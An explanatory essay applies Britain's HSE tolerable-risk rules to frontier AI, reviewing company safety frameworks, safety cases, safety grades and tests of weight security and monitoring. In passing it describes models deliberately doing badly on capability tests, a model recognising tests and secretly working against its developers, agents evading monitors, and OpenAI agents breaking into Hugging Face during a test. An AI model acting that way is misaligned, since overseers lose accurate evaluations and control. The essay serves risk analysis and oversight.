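Spending that passes a cost-benefit test can still leave a great deal of risk. Regulators of chemical works, oil platforms and other dangerous sites usually start by stating the highest level of risk they will accept. The company then estimates the residual risk of its site and adds safety measures until the estimate falls below that level. It has to spend whatever this takes or stop operating.

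### The British rule

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out an unusually explicit standard that sorted risks by a person's yearly chance of death.

| Yearly chance of death | How HSE treats the risk |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except for exceptional reasons |
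| Between that limit and about 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below about 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

HSE is stricter about the public because other people impose the risk on them.

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a mining death. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The employer has to prove the disproportion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let a company refuse any measure that costs slightly more than it is worth, whereas the British rule requires the cost to be several times higher than that.

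The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has never fixed how many times greater than its benefit a safety measure's cost must be before an operator can reject it. In evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones.

### A worked example

Suppose 500 people live near a tank of toxic gas, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed by a leak each year. That is twice the limit for the public, so the company must reduce the risk or remove the tank, however profitable the tank is. It installs gas detectors and automatic valves, which lower the risk to 1 in 20,000.

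The risk is now in the middle band, and the company has to consider further measures. A second wall around the tank would cost £3 million, last 25 years and lower the risk to 1 in 100,000. Over that time it would prevent half a death on average:

500 × (1/20,000 − 1/100,000) × 25 = 0.5

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the wall is worth £1 million, a third of its cost, so an economist would advise against building it. But if the regulator applies a factor of 5, the company must build it, because it could refuse only if the wall cost more than £5 million.

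Moving the tank to an empty valley would cost £40 million and lower the risk further, to 1 in 1,000,000. That would prevent about 0.11 deaths over 25 years, a benefit valued at £225,000. The cost is nearly 180 times the benefit, so the company may refuse. That leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the legal limit but still ten times the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

The company's spending matters only when it wants to refuse a safety measure. It can't satisfy the regulator by showing that it spent more than last year or more than its competitors.

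### What the limits would mean for AI

HSE wrote its limits for sites that endanger a workforce or a neighbourhood. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at the limit for the public, but expected deaths would be about 800,000 a year.

HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that could kill many people at once. HSE considers a risk of 50 or more deaths from one industrial site intolerable if it is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. An accident that kills exactly 50 people at that rate causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. To keep the same average for an accident that kills 8 billion, the yearly risk would have to be 1 in 800 billion.

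Nobody could demonstrate a figure that low, and it would be strange to demand it of a technology that might also save many lives. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, which sounds strict, would be lenient for extinction. Applying the British method to AI requires choosing a limit somewhere in this enormous range, and no government has done so yet.

### What the companies had promised by 2025

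*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that none of the five stated how much residual risk it considered acceptable or described any plan to estimate that risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on building superintelligence, published the review as its authors' own opinion.

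The companies had instead listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. This is a sensible place to start, because developers can test what a model can do before anyone comes to harm. But as Collman and colleagues point out, a test can show only that a model has at least a certain level of ability. Someone else may get more out of the model later, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on the test. None of the companies allowed adequately for the possibility that tests would miss a danger.

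A list also leaves out whatever its writers did not think of or understand. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. It also promised to make a compelling case that nothing it had failed to evaluate posed a substantial risk. The reviewers thought these statements were inconsistent. Anthropic could have justified the omission by arguing that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage, but not by citing its own lack of understanding.

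The reviewers contrast this with the petroleum industry, where managers either sign off on a documented risk or plan how to reduce it, and investigators use near misses to find risks nobody had documented. They also praise NASA for publishing its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. They accept that a company's first number may be a guess, as long as the company updates it as it learns more.

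NASA's history also shows how wrong such guesses can be. In his appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' estimate gave them false confidence, but because they had stated it, Feynman could compare it with the engineers' estimate and ask where it came from.

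The reviewers think that building superintelligence with present knowledge would most likely end in disaster, so they would probably object to any number a company gave. That doesn't weaken their main finding, which anyone can check by reading the policies. They also suspect that companies leave numbers out because an honest estimate would alarm investors and lawmakers. Companies do have that incentive, but a company that had no idea what the number was would also leave it out.

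### What changed afterwards

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of them set capability thresholds and eight described conditions under which they would halt development. Most of the thresholds still described what a model could do. One of Anthropic's, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI and Magic relied more on numbers, but these were test scores rather than probabilities of disaster.

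New laws have made the policies more formal without setting a limit on risk. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Under the European Union's code of practice, as METR quotes it, companies should define measurable tiers of risk, but they may define them by capabilities alone.

OpenAI wrote a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. In August the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

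Anthropic moved away from a fixed standard. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to arrange its plans and finances so that it could pause training. The company had removed that promise by March 2025, but it was still committed to stopping development if a model needed safeguards it could not provide. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

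Anthropic gave its competitors' speed as the reason. It replaced the pledge with regular Risk Reports on its models and a published plan for its safety work, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

The new policy is better in one respect, because a Risk Report gives outsiders reasoning to criticise, and Collman and colleagues had complained that companies don't show theirs. The old pledge may also have been worth less than it seemed, since Anthropic might have broken it under pressure. But Anthropic's duty to stop used to depend on its own safeguards and now depends partly on how its rivals are doing. Anthropic could fall short of its own safety requirements and carry on because it was not far enough ahead of its rivals.

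The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges depend on competitors. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

### Marginal risk as a standard

These changes move companies towards judging themselves by marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what would exist without it. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival, the possibility that Rodriguez described. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

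Amodei uses the same kind of comparison to justify Anthropic's existence. He argues that by working carefully and setting an example, the company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without it.

Every company in an industry can pass this test while the total risk stays high. Suppose five companies are racing to build a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever of them builds it. If one drops out, one of the other four builds it a little later, and the chance is still 20%. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the 20% risk would disappear if all five stopped.

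If the companies differ, the test becomes even easier to pass. A company that is slightly more careful than its likely replacement has a negative marginal risk, because its departure would increase the total risk. The standard it has to meet therefore depends on how careful its rivals are, and if they become less careful, it can become less careful too and still pass.

Marginal risk is also hard to estimate. A company has to guess what its rivals would do without it, including how much its own progress speeds them up. thezvi, for example, complains that Anthropic draws other companies into a race. Collman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had never published an estimate of the risk it causes compared with the risk it prevents. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic meets even the more lenient standard.

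This kind of defence fails under British law. An employer can't keep an illegally dangerous factory open on the grounds that someone else would run a worse one, because HSE can inspect the other factory too. A company in an industry without such a regulator has a real dilemma, and marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether it should quit. But governments have to decide whether the industry as a whole is safe enough, and marginal risk is a poor measure for that.

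### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company argues that its residual risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to find the hazards and show that it has controlled them, and the regulator can refuse permission to operate.

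In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying this to AI development by requiring companies to produce a safety case before continuing frontier training. Amodei suggested something similar the same month. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favoured checkpoints that would require evidence of specific safety properties before a model that had reached a defined level of capability could advance or be deployed.

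Such standards are attractive because they would slow progress by as much as safety requires. A company with good evidence could continue immediately, while one without it would have to wait, whether for six weeks or six years. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that pacing by risk would be ideal if implemented well. Companies would even have a reason to agree on safer methods that are ten times less efficient, since those would lower the risk each company had to justify. But the group worried that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves more room for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse the rules.

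By November the group was arguing against relying on the method for now. Westover (2026) makes two main objections in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. One is that a rule about deployment acts too late and covers too little. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company with poor security can also be a danger even if it never deploys anything dangerous, because a thief could steal its models or training methods.

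He adds that other governments are unlikely to believe a company's promise to stop later, whereas a company shows that it is serious by accepting a costly slowdown now. A strict rule on deployment could also discourage companies from releasing models or testing them on risky tasks, so the public would know less about what the newest models can do.

This objection is strongest against a rule that covers only deployment. OpenAI's proposal also covers training, and the risk assessments that Amodei wants before training would cover security, alignment and monitoring. A regulator could refuse to let training begin until the company had shown that it could protect the trained model. That would address the concern about model theft, though the regulator might still leave too little margin before the danger began.

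Westover also objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and this objection is harder to answer. A company can argue that a weak model couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. OpenAI can no longer argue this about Astra's hacking ability, so it has to show either that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not attack anyone.

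A small calculation shows how much evidence the second claim needs. Suppose that an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly working against its developers, and wants to bring that down to 1 in 1,000. The odds have to fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 999, so the assessor needs evidence about 250 times as likely to come from a trustworthy model as from a treacherous one:

999 ÷ 4 ≈ 250

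Suppose also that a trustworthy model always passes a test, while a treacherous one recognises half of the tests and passes only those. The trustworthy model is then twice as likely to pass any given test. Eight passes would be enough if the tests were independent, since 2⁸ = 256. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others built the same way. If it recognises all of them by the same clue, a hundred passes provide no more evidence than one.

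The assessor would therefore have to judge how different the tests really are, and Westover expects such judgments to be confusing and controversial. Since companies are under great pressure to continue, he thinks auditors will probably approve dangerous models, which would then carry "a stamp of approval". He also mentions, as smaller problems, that auditors might favour some companies and that the method might delay development for too long.

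His main fear has a precedent. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft had a safety case, but that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the danger. The Nimrod had flown for decades, and companies preparing a safety case for a new kind of AI would have much less experience to draw on.

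Westover wants fixed limits in the meantime. He suggests barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for it at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Companies would also have to secure themselves against national intelligence agencies. These limits are easier to check than a safety case, but like every input standard, they don't show that the required amount is enough, and six months may be too short. He would use the time partly to develop a proper science of risk assessment.

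Lifland applies the same objection to Amodei's proposal to block models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He still thinks governments should have the power to block a model, because he trusts them more than companies to weigh the risks. A government could combine the two approaches by imposing fixed limits now and allowing a company to exceed them later, once its safety case persuades assessors who have no stake in the outcome.

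### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute instead grades companies' practices. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six subjects. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade for each subject. They graded against absolute standards and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their scores.

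| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling extremely capable AI. The institute states in its summary that no company exceeded C−, and the best grade in its table is D+. Panel members called the companies' efforts so far "entirely inadequate". They also questioned how much the companies rely on looking inside models and reading their reasoning, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

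The panel includes experts such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute. But several members have campaigned publicly about the dangers of AI, and so has the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it took part in the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose marks just for disagreeing with the people grading it, though two indicators can't explain grades this low.

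The grades are also expert opinions about practices, and they don't measure how much risk remains. Mistral got an F for existential safety, partly because its leaders dismiss the danger, and Anthropic got a D+. Yet Anthropic probably creates more existential risk, because its models are far more capable. If the problem is hard enough, even a company with an A could be creating an unacceptable risk.

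The index is more useful for finding specific gaps. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release without executives' agreement, and it recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. A limit on risk has little effect if nobody has the authority to enforce it. The institute also wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk, much as Collman and colleagues had requested a year earlier.

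### What can be checked without failure statistics

The main objection to using the British method for AI is the lack of failure statistics. HSE can draw on decades of leaks, fires and falls, but no AI system has caused a disaster on the scale that critics fear. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal piece by two longtime skeptics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, warns against the mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims" about such disasters. The two writers admit to no special knowledge of AI, but their warning is sound. A company that reported a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 12,800 would be claiming a precision that nobody has.

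The same writers accept that AI can do terrible damage without being conscious or autonomous, and they recommend studying how a disaster could actually happen. Nuclear engineers did this before they had much experience of reactor accidents. They broke an accident down into smaller failures, estimated how often each one happened, and combined the estimates.

Suppose a thief has to get past three barriers to copy a model's weights, and has a 1 in 10 chance at each. If the barriers are independent, the thief succeeds 1 time in 1,000. If one stolen administrator password opens all three, the chance is 1 in 10. Overlooking one connection between the barriers can therefore make an estimate like this wrong by a factor of 100, and an intelligent attacker will look for that connection. The estimate is mainly useful for showing the company which connection to look for.

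Some of the smaller failures can be tested directly, and theft of model weights is probably the best example. RAND, a research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
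| 2 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Eleven of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared had promised to secure their weights. Such a promise becomes testable once the company names a level. An assessor could hire ten separate teams, give each of them the resources of a level 3 attacker, and see whether any reaches the weights. If all ten failed, the assessor could be 95% confident that a team of that kind succeeds less than about 26% of the time:

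1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Thirty failures would lower the figure to about 10%. The tests might cost $10 million to $30 million, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing power. They couldn't show that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000, and the results would go out of date as attackers got better AI. But they would reveal much more about the danger of theft than the number of flaws a company has fixed does.

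Some evidence suggests the leading companies would do badly at the higher levels. Westover cites news coverage of researchers from a security start-up, Cathedral, who got inside Anthropic, and of former government staffers who claimed to have hacked the company in less than 12 hours. Getting into a company's systems doesn't mean reaching its weights, but a state agency would have far more than 12 hours. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. This is a plausible opinion rather than an established fact. He suggests Congress could require companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models.

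Assessors could test monitoring in a similar way, by planting harmful actions among the work of a company's agents and counting how many the monitors miss. If the monitors caught all of 1,000 planted actions, the assessor could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 0.3% of similar actions. This test has a serious limitation, because an agent trying to avoid detection would choose a kind of action the assessors had not thought of. METR and Redwood found a weakness of this sort at OpenAI.

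Tests like these are better at showing that an effort is inadequate than that it is adequate. If stealing a model could lead to a catastrophe and a team with $1 million can steal it, the company's security is too weak, however much it has spent. If the team fails, the assessor still knows little about whether the model itself can be trusted, and nobody yet has a test of that as good as hiring a team to try to steal the model is for security.
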